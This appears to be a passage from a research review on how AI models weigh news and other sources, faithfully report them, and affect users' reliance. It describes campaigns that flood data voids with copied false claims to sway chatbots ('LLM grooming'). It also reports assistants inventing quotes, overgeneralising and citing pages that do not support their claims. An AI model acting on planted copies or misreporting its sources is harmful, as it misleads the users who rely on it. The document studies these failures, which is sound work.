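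To test whether a model trusts real outlets the right amount, researchers need to know each outlet's typical error on each kind of question. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that a source can be reliable on one topic and not on another, and that nobody has data on this at scale. Researchers could collect some by comparing the figures that outlets have published on, say, drug risks or school statistics with the official ones. Without it, they can still test whether a model ranks real outlets in a sensible order.

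## What leads models to prefer one source over another

The models in Learn2Discern barely responded to whether an outlet was reliable, yet other researchers have found models with strong and consistent preferences among sources. These researchers gave the models a different task, which explains much of the gap. ("Prefer" is shorthand. A model prefers a source if attaching that source's name to a claim makes the model more likely to choose the claim.)

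### Institutions before individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used invented people, companies, buildings and events, so no model could know the answers from training. They changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other. For example, one table might give a woman's profession as nurse and the other as teacher, and the model had to choose one.

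They asked each question without sources and then again with an invented source above each table:

source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 75% when "nurse" comes from a civil registry and "teacher" from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes any preference the model already had for "nurse". Schuster and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders, because models often favor one position over the other.

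All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

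This order makes sense for facts that a registry records, but less for something such as a government's account of its own failures. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that this order is right, and they note that lobbyists can capture institutions. In the heartburn case, the order would favor the regulator's page even though that page predates the kidney study.

Models do not always follow the sources they say they trust. The researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its behavior, but stronger. In 38, the model significantly favored one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict between them.

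The models also rarely declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 gave it an average probability below 3%, even when no sources were named and so the models had no basis for choosing.

### Familiar names

Models also have preferences among real publications. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning, attributed to different sources, and asked which was better or, for news stories, which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

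Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the topic. Models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They also made mistakes, such as ranking a physics and mathematics journal above a specialist conference for papers on computational linguistics. Topic mattered less for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many topics.

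Khan and colleagues tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, so they chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased the skew.

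Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. When choosing among Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest one 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. It may therefore be easier to get a model to consider something than to disregard something it has already read.

A model's preference for a source can depend on which of its names is used. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53%, close to chance, under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that reliance on the form of a name could help impostors who imitate a trusted source's name.

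The models used credentials inconsistently. They treated a source described as "established in" a given year differently from one described by the equivalent age in years, and some preferred news accounts with fewer followers. The latter conflicts with Schuster and colleagues' finding that every model favored popularity, so the effect of popularity probably depends on how the prompt presents it.

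Khan and colleagues also tested whether models rank news outlets higher when their names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. This did not explain the rankings, since Fox News appeared near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC but ranked low, while they ranked high.

### Hearsay and the reach of a good record

Models can respond to how a claim reaches them even when they know nothing about who made it. In Jhang's tests of hearsay, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved by an average of 25.3 percentage points when the prompt presented information as learned, and by 5.4 points less, about a fifth, when "someone said" the same thing. Hearsay also raised the share of estimates that moved in the wrong direction, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for a smaller model, OLMo-2. Simply discounting hearsay would explain the smaller movements but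 not the additional ones in the wrong direction. Jhang's materials specify only the right direction, so it is unclear from them whether a fifth is the right discount.

Which source a model prefers may also depend on what the source is talking about. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, adapted a study in which people from 24 countries rated meaningless New Age statements. People found the statements more credible from a physicist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). Guan tested six models, each in the role of the original participants and also as itself. The spiritual leader got the higher rating in 10 of these 12 combinations. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them just as meaningless, the physicist got the higher rating in 10 of the 12. The models apparently favored the speaker who fit the wording.

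Guan also tested how far a good track record carries over to other subjects. In an invented village, one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each then endorsed explanations of local events. Five of the six models gave natural explanations, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, 18 to 30 points more credence (out of 100) when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, such as spirits from a burial ground, the difference was at most 6 points. This gap could arise because the models gave spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with, but it remained in four of those five models when Guan set the story in a world where spirits exist.

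The models may have trusted the better forecaster too much on natural causes. Predicting river levels is weak evidence that someone can diagnose a fever, just as two years of correct tax answers are weak evidence that an assistant can judge medical sources. When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post for his predictions, his advantage on natural explanations shrank by about 5 to 18 points in every model, although his record was the same.

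### Why strong preferences and weak sensitivity can coexist

| | Learn2Discern | Schuster and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model starts with | Its own answer | No knowledge of the facts | Two texts with the same meaning |
| What it decides | Whether and how far to change a number | Which of two claims to accept | Which text is better |
| How the sources differ | News outlets of high and low reliability | Types of source, or their popularity | News outlets, journals, online shops |
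| Effect of the source | Almost none | Strong | Strong in larger models |

The choice of models can't explain the contrast, because GPT-4.1 mini had some of the strongest preferences in Khan and colleagues' tests but a source discernment of only 0.04 in Learn2Discern.

The task matters more, because a source's name has less effect when the model already favors an answer. When a model has to choose between two claims it knows nothing about, even a weak reason can decide its choice. Suppose a source's name doubles the odds of its claim. If the model would otherwise be split evenly, the claim's probability rises from 50% to 67%. If the model already gives the claim 95%, the probability rises only to 97%, and a model that is sure of a different answer may not be swayed at all. In Learn2Discern, models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials.

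The sources differ as well. A government registry and an anonymous account are less alike than two news sites, and the distinction between them appears throughout the text that models learn from. Learn2Discern included only news sites, and Ashkinaze and colleagues chose equal numbers of reliable and unreliable ones at each level of popularity, so a model that favored sources only for their popularity would have shown no sensitivity to reliability.

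Khan and colleagues' finding that models have strong preferences among news outlets still needs explaining. Unlike a question about a country's pupils and teachers, their question about journalistic standards prompts a model to judge the outlet. A strong preference may also be inaccurate, since a model can consistently favor an outlet for its fame or politics.

Researchers could test this account by using the same outlets and questions for both tasks. A model would choose between two outlets' conflicting figures and, in separate trials, revise its own answer after seeing one outlet's figure. If the account is right, the outlet's name should matter much more in the first task.

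An assistant has to choose between texts labeled by source, and also to weigh a single text against what it learned in training. If a regulator and a law firm disagree about the heartburn drug, the type of source will probably influence its choice. The name on a page may hardly matter when that page is the only one it finds and contradicts its training.

A model can respond to the right evidence but by the wrong amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, had seven models decide how far to rely on an imperfect partner. In 36 pairs of cases where the evidence about the partner differed between the two cases, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but it made the best choice in both cases in only 86% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 36.

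### Why ten copies should count as one

In the earlier example, the model's prior estimate was 40, with a variance of 100. The less accurate source's error had a variance of 400, so one report of 60 from that source deserved a weight of only 0.2.

Suppose ten newspapers print 60. If each had researched the figure separately, their errors would partly cancel, and the variance of their average would be 400 ÷ 10 = 40. The right weight on that average would be 100 ÷ (100 + 40) = 0.71, and the right estimate would be about 54. But if all ten had reprinted one agency's story, they would share its error, so the variance would still be 400 and the right weight would still be 0.2.

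| The ten reports | Weight given | Typical error of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.71 (calibrated) | 5.3 |
| Copies | 0.2 (calibrated) | 8.9 |
| Copies | 0.71 | 14.6 |

A model that ignored all ten would have an error of 10, so mistaking copies for independent reports is worse than reading nothing.

Many reports fall between these cases. Suppose ten reporters start from the same press release but each makes some calls, so that half of the error variance is shared and half is their own. The variance of their average is then 200 + 200 ÷ 10 = 220, and the right weight for that average is 0.31. Even an unlimited number of such reports would raise the weight only to 0.33, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared half.

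By Goldman's reasoning about agreement, a reprint can still carry a little information if editors refuse stories they doubt.

Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. They consider this a minimum, because their sample left out many articles that could have matched. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

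### How repetition moves models

Repetition can reverse a model's preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's claim against a claim from social media, the least trusted type, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

- **Two accounts, two tables:** each account had its own copy of the table. The models' preference shifted toward social media by an average of 34 percentage points.
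- **Two accounts, one table:** both names appeared above a single table. The shift was only 6 points.
- **One account, two tables:** the same account's table appeared twice. The shift was 30 points.

In the first and third settings, all 13 models came to favor the social media claim. In the second setting, which added a supporter without repeating the text, the models still preferred the government. The repeated text evidently influenced them far more than the number of people supporting the claim.

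Metales and colleagues tested whether models would accept a claim when nothing contradicted it. They gave four models 80 false statements about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the statements.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
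| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two smaller models accepted statements much more often with three copies of a report than with one, and the note made no significant difference. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies was not significant, and Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overcorrected, rejecting every statement with the note attached, including the true ones. It should have treated the copies as one report, which it accepted 64% of the time.

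The number of outlets mattered too. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the statements when all three copies came from one outlet, though repetition by a single account had swayed the same model in Schuster and colleagues' test. Repetition by one source may matter more when a model chooses between rival claims than when it judges a claim alone.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a retrieved document left the overall accuracy of the answers unchanged. The copies may still have changed individual answers, if they corrected about as many as they made wrong.

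Schuster and colleagues first tried to reduce the effect by instructing models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original order of preference. They then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They recorded the answer probabilities of an unchanged copy of the model, the "teacher", for conflicts without repetition. They showed the "student" the same conflicts with one table repeated and adjusted it until its probabilities were close to the teacher's.

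Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points in conflicts between a government source and an unsourced claim. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked for types of source that the training had not included, but Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model and on invented tables.

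Developers can also remove copies before a model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real news articles and showed each model only one report from each group of copies. Phi-4's acceptance of the false claims fell from roughly 60% to 9% for direct copies and 14% for copies that another model had reworded. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points, though Llama 3.2's fell by 10.

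The filter is weak on ordinary journalism. Reporters who rewrite a press release usually add new names and figures, and the test for reworded copies recognized only 17% of real articles that shared a source. In the heartburn case, the filter could easily count the newspaper story and the university's press release as two sources. It also doesn't help when separate outlets agree to publish the same lie.

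### Planted content

These results suggest that people who want to influence AI answers can partly make up for low credibility with volume, especially on subjects that few others have written about. Ten copies of a false claim may have little effect against hundreds of independent reports, but they may be all an assistant finds on an obscure subject. Researchers call this kind of gap in reliable coverage a data void.

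The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media and influencers rather than writing its own. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

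Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims differ widely. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that they did so in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticized that test for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers toward the 33% even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. Its own test, in April 2025, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok repeatedly from two countries, producing 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most answers that cited a Pravda site disputed the claim or called it unverified, but about a third of those that didn't endorse the claim presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

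The same researchers concluded that data voids explained the citations better than grooming did, because chatbots cited Pravda sites almost entirely on narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. They reasoned that successful grooming would have produced citations on many kinds of question. But planted copies should also work best where few other sources cover the topic, so this pattern fits both explanations.

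Grooming and data voids can also work together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids, and the researchers who doubt grooming acknowledge that someone can create a void deliberately. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that reach them after spreading through fringe websites. More reliable reporting on neglected subjects would help in either case, while filtering out copies would help mainly against repetition.

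More recent tests also gave conflicting results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, though some AI summaries in search results called for more caution. But *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

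The testers chose questions about known falsehoods, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary answers contain planted claims. They also don't measure how often planting caused the error, because a chatbot may also repeat a false claim when the user's question assumes it is true. Researchers could measure the effect of planting by asking chatbots the same questions before and after copies of a false story appear, then comparing the results with those for similar stories that nobody copied.

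## How faithfully AI assistants report what their sources say

Assistants may also misreport the sources they choose. Auditors can check for this more easily than for poor weighing of sources, because they can compare an answer with the pages it cites without deciding how much weight each page deserves.

### Four faults

Suppose the kidney study followed only people over 60, and its authors warned that other illnesses might explain the higher risk. An assistant that retrieved the journal article could still misreport it in four ways.

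| Fault | The assistant's sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | "The risk grows with the dose." | The researchers did not compare doses. |
| Overgeneralization | "The drug damages the kidneys." | They found a link in people over 60 and could not establish the cause. |
| Lost uncertainty or disagreement | "Users had 30% more kidney disease." | The authors' warning about other illnesses is missing. |
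| Unsupportive citation | "13 in 10,000 users developed kidney disease", with a link to the regulator | The regulator's page predates the study. |

An audit for only one of these faults can miss the others. The sentence with the bad link and the one about 30% are both true, and the second misleads only because of what the assistant left out.

AI assistants can leave out more than caveats. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. Participants objected to answers that omitted essential advice, such as a safety plan for someone with a violent partner, or that listed points in an order that wrongly suggested a ranking.

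An assistant that accurately repeats an exaggerated press release commits none of the four faults, because the mistake was relying on that source, not misreporting it.

### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. In the audit, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists did not know which assistant had produced which answer. They called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

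| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant inaccuracies in 18 to 22% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the others exceeded 24%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%. The 31% figure for sourcing problems includes answers with no links at all, so it is not a rate of misleading citations.

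In one case, Gemini misstated a new law by saying that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, when the law banned selling and supplying them. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations, including invented quotes.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. EBU (2025) states that its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favoring one product, but they could still have judged all of the assistants too harshly.

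The journalists also did not rate human-written articles on the same scale, but an older study gives a rough idea of what they might have found. In *Accuracy Matters*, Maier (2005) asked people who had been sources for stories in 14 US newspapers to check those stories, and they reported errors in 61% of them. That figure includes minor errors, so it is more comparable to the 81% of AI answers with any problem than to the 45%.

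The questions came from real searches, and the EBU and BBC did not select them for difficulty, so the results are closer to daily use than those of most audits. But each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few users would do. Results also varied widely by topic. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

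The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to repeat the research regularly. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in its appeals to policymakers in July 2026, although the figure described assistants that were by then a year old.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day in six languages. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. On a sample of questions without answer options, scores were on average 16 to 17% lower. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and for Hindi questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

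More than 70% of the errors arose because a chatbot retrieved the wrong page or found nothing relevant. When it had a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. So for a single name, date or number, misreading a page seems to be a much smaller problem than finding the right one. But each question asked for one detail, so the test could not detect whether chatbots overgeneralized or left out caveats.

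Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes these subtler faults. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that also builds AI tools, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, but several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. This overgeneralization could lead someone in Scotland to follow an English rule.

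An audit that combines several faults in one score can show a much higher failure rate than one that counts only factual errors. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The share that contained a factual error was lower but still high, at nearly 36%.

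### Known false claims

Other auditors check whether chatbots repeat false stories that are already circulating. NewsGuard, which runs many of these audits, sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims. AI companies are potential customers, so NewsGuard benefits if people think chatbots need such data.

NPR worked with NewsGuard to test how chatbots respond to foreign propaganda, but judged the answers itself. For each of 15 false stories, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

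Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports the worst failures. The chatbots did not challenge the false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). On 18 of 120 pages of ordinary search results (15%), every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The comparison was lenient toward search engines because a page passed if it contained one sound link, even though the user might click on another.

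NPR took part in the EBU and BBC audit and competes with AI companies for readers, so it had some reason to prefer a worse result for the chatbots. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.

In some of the mixed answers, the caveat came too late to help. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers said to have stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found.

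Chatbots can also handle the same false story very differently. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate audit by NewsGuard, Copilot gave a false figure for a similar petition and cited an article from a network of fake news sites as support.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report for NewsGuard that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Failing to debunk a claim could mean either repeating it or refusing to answer, and the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but does not give her a false belief.

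Google objected that people rarely ask the kind of questions used in NPR's test. If so, the failure rate is a poor guide to how often chatbots err in daily use. Suppose a chatbot gets 35% of questions about circulating falsehoods wrong and 5% of all others, and one question in 100 concerns such a falsehood. Its overall error rate would be 5.3% (0.01 × 35% + 0.99 × 5%). But many people may ask about a false story on the day it spreads, and for them the relevant error rate is 35%.

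The failure rate also depends on whether anyone has already debunked the story. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no such fact-checker had addressed. NewsGuard's audits use only stories it has already checked, so they may understate how often models fail on new falsehoods.

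Users can also introduce a falsehood by accident, for example by misremembering a headline. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by altering details in their questions. Models that scored 88 to 96% on the correct versions scored 19 to 70% on the altered ones, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested for overgeneralization by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. A typical overgeneralization changed "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". Even when prompted for accuracy, most of the models generalized more broadly than the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so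 in 26 to 73% of cases.

The study also compared the models' summaries with summaries people had written of the same kind of research. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. For example, if 10% of the human summaries overgeneralized, 35% of the models' would, and if 40% did, 76% of the models' would.

Some of these generalizations are harmless. Doctors often write "the drug lowers blood pressure" after many trials, and readers understand that the drug does not work for everyone. The same wording is misleading after one observational study of people over 60. All ten models are old, so the percentages are poor estimates for today's assistants.

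Science writing for the public sets a lower standard for AI assistants than careful summaries do. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in the *BMJ*, examined 462 press releases on health research from British universities and found exaggerated claims about causes in 33% of them. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The woman with the heartburn drug might therefore have read "causes" in her newspaper even if she had never used an AI assistant. An assistant that read the journal article and kept its wording would be more accurate than many news stories, while one that relied on the press release would repeat any exaggeration in it.

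### Citations

Three recent audits of Google's AI Overviews checked whether the linked pages support the text. The share they found unsupported ranges from 11% to 56%, largely because they measured different things.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The researchers counted all three groups as unsupported, 11.0% of the claims in total.

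Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. In the other two, one in each of two samples of 20, the model had wrongly judged a fact to be supported. If 5% of all the facts it judged supported were unsupported, the true rate of unsupported facts would be about 15%, but two errors are too few to correct the rate reliably.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?* Most of the questions were far longer than an ordinary search. The researchers checked the answers with HallOumi, a program that compares statements with source texts, and corrected for its tendency to be stricter than people. They estimate that 43% of the cited statements were not supported by the cited sources, with a plausible range of 31 to 55%. Of all statements, cited or not, 21% were factual claims with no citation. One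 AI overview, written for the parent of a child who had bumped their head, included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

The start-up Oumi, which developed HallOumi and so gains from interest in such checks, ran the third audit for the *New York Times*. The Decoder reports in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* that the audit covered 4,326 searches and that the links did not support 56% of the correct answers. Google said the study had "serious holes". Webb (2026) indicates in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the questions came from SimpleQA. OpenAI built that set by choosing short factual questions that earlier models tended to get wrong.

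| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, mostly on sports and entertainment | Long health questions | Short factual questions |
| What they checked | Single facts | Statements with a citation | Correct answers |
| Unsupported | 11% | 43% | 56% |

Xu and colleagues counted a fact as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, so a true sentence with the wrong link would pass if another cited page supported it. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for it, so their method could catch wrong links.

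Error rates also depend on whether an audit counts facts or whole answers. An average overview in the first audit contained 13 facts, of which 1.4, or 11%, were unsupported. If the errors were spread at random, 78% of overviews would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but an 11% error rate per fact can still mean that most answers contain a mistake. The 11% is therefore not directly comparable with the 45% in the EBU and BBC audit, which counted whole answers.

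Human authors misreport their sources too. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled earlier studies and found that about 25% of references misrepresented the cited work, with 12% of all references seriously wrong. News reports about AI also contain such errors. NPR reported that a small fraction of the unsupported claims in the audit of trending searches were fabricated and that the rest lacked citations. In fact, all of the unsupported claims had citations. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted on more than a third of these claims and did not address the rest.

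Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between how well the citations supported an overview and its score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). GPT-4.1 graded the overviews using criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. Gemini may have produced much of the text from its training and added links afterwards, but the researchers could not test this.

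The overviews' main weakness was leaving out information. They earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements. The doctors had written the criteria for longer chatbot answers, which partly explains the low completeness score but does not excuse the more serious errors. Where the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews made such a claim.

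### Changes between model generations

Assistants now give more correct answers. In Oumi's audit, the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the links did not support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that answers both correct and supported by their links fell from 54% to 40% of the total.

The BBC's own journalists rated AI assistants' answers in December 2024 and again in mid-2025. The share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance because the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers. The comparison may understate the progress because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants, but it may also overstate it because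 the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

NewsGuard's yearly figures seem to show the opposite trend. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to none as chatbots gained access to the web. If the remaining responses were debunkings, their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. Excluding refusals, the share of responses with a false claim still rose, from 26% to 35%.

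Assistants show less sign of progress in conveying uncertainty. Those in the EBU and BBC audit refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and one BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when the honest answer was "we don't know". Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. A better model may therefore report the figures of 13 and 10 in 10,000 correctly but be no more likely to mention that other illnesses could explain the difference.

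## Whether users catch the errors and end up better informed

The third premise is that users do not catch the errors AI systems make. Even if that is true, they may know more than they would without AI.

### Relying on advice too much or too little

A person relies appropriately on an assistant if she follows its correct advice and rejects its wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In the heartburn case, a woman over-relies if she stops her pills because an assistant wrongly wrote "causes", and under-relies if she ignores correct advice to talk to her doctor first.

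In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates for measuring such reliance. A person first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer and may change her own.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of her own wrong answers that she corrects when the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of her own right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong.

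| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Her final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Both rates exclude questions on which she and the AI agree from the start, because her final answer to them doesn't show whose judgment she relied on.

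Like the weight of advice, both rates require users to give an answer before they see the assistant's. The question must also have a right answer, so the rates could show how well people use an assistant to find out whether a study established a cause, but not how well they use one to decide whether relief from heartburn is worth a small risk.

### When checking beats deferring

Suppose a person faces 1,000 questions. Alone she would be right on 600, and the AI is right on 850. Both are right on 530, only the AI on 320, only the person on 70, and neither on 80. If the answers they share stand, and she never finds the right answer when both are wrong, then:

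right in the end = 530 + 320 × relative AI reliance + 70 × relative self-reliance

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a better AI that is right on 950 questions. The AI and the person are both right on 580, only the AI on 370, and only the person on 20.

| What she does | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept | Right with the first AI | Right with the better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
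| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 600 | 600 |
| Always defers | 100% | 0% | 850 | 950 |
| Checks poorly | 80% | 30% | 807 | 882 |
| Checks well | 90% | 60% | 860 | 925 |
| Never errs in choosing | 100% | 100% | 920 | 970 |

The poor checker would do better to accept everything the AI says. She keeps 21 of her own right answers when the AI is wrong, but rejects 64 good corrections. The good checker keeps 42 and rejects 32, so she gets 10 more answers right than the AI does. With the better AI, a checker of the same skill gets 25 fewer right than the AI, because she has fewer AI errors to catch and more good corrections to reject by mistake.

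If she keeps 60% of her own right answers, she has to accept more than 87% of the first AI's corrections to do better than she would by deferring, and more than 97% of the better AI's. This arithmetic is also the practical case for Zagzebski's preemption thesis.

Every mistake counts equally in the totals. A person who ends up with 807 right answers may still be better off than one with 850 if the errors she catches are the dangerous ones. She can also improve her chances of being right by checking with a pharmacist instead of relying on her own hunches.

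Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment were much more reluctant to follow advice than either checker in the table. The researchers asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were real or fake and gave them a program's verdict. Without explanations, participants accepted 30% of the corrections they needed and kept 72% of their own right answers. At those rates, the person in the example would get 675 answers right, 175 fewer than if she always deferred. Caution was reasonable in this experiment because the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the program's verdicts were wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was.

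### Why trust ratings are a poor guide

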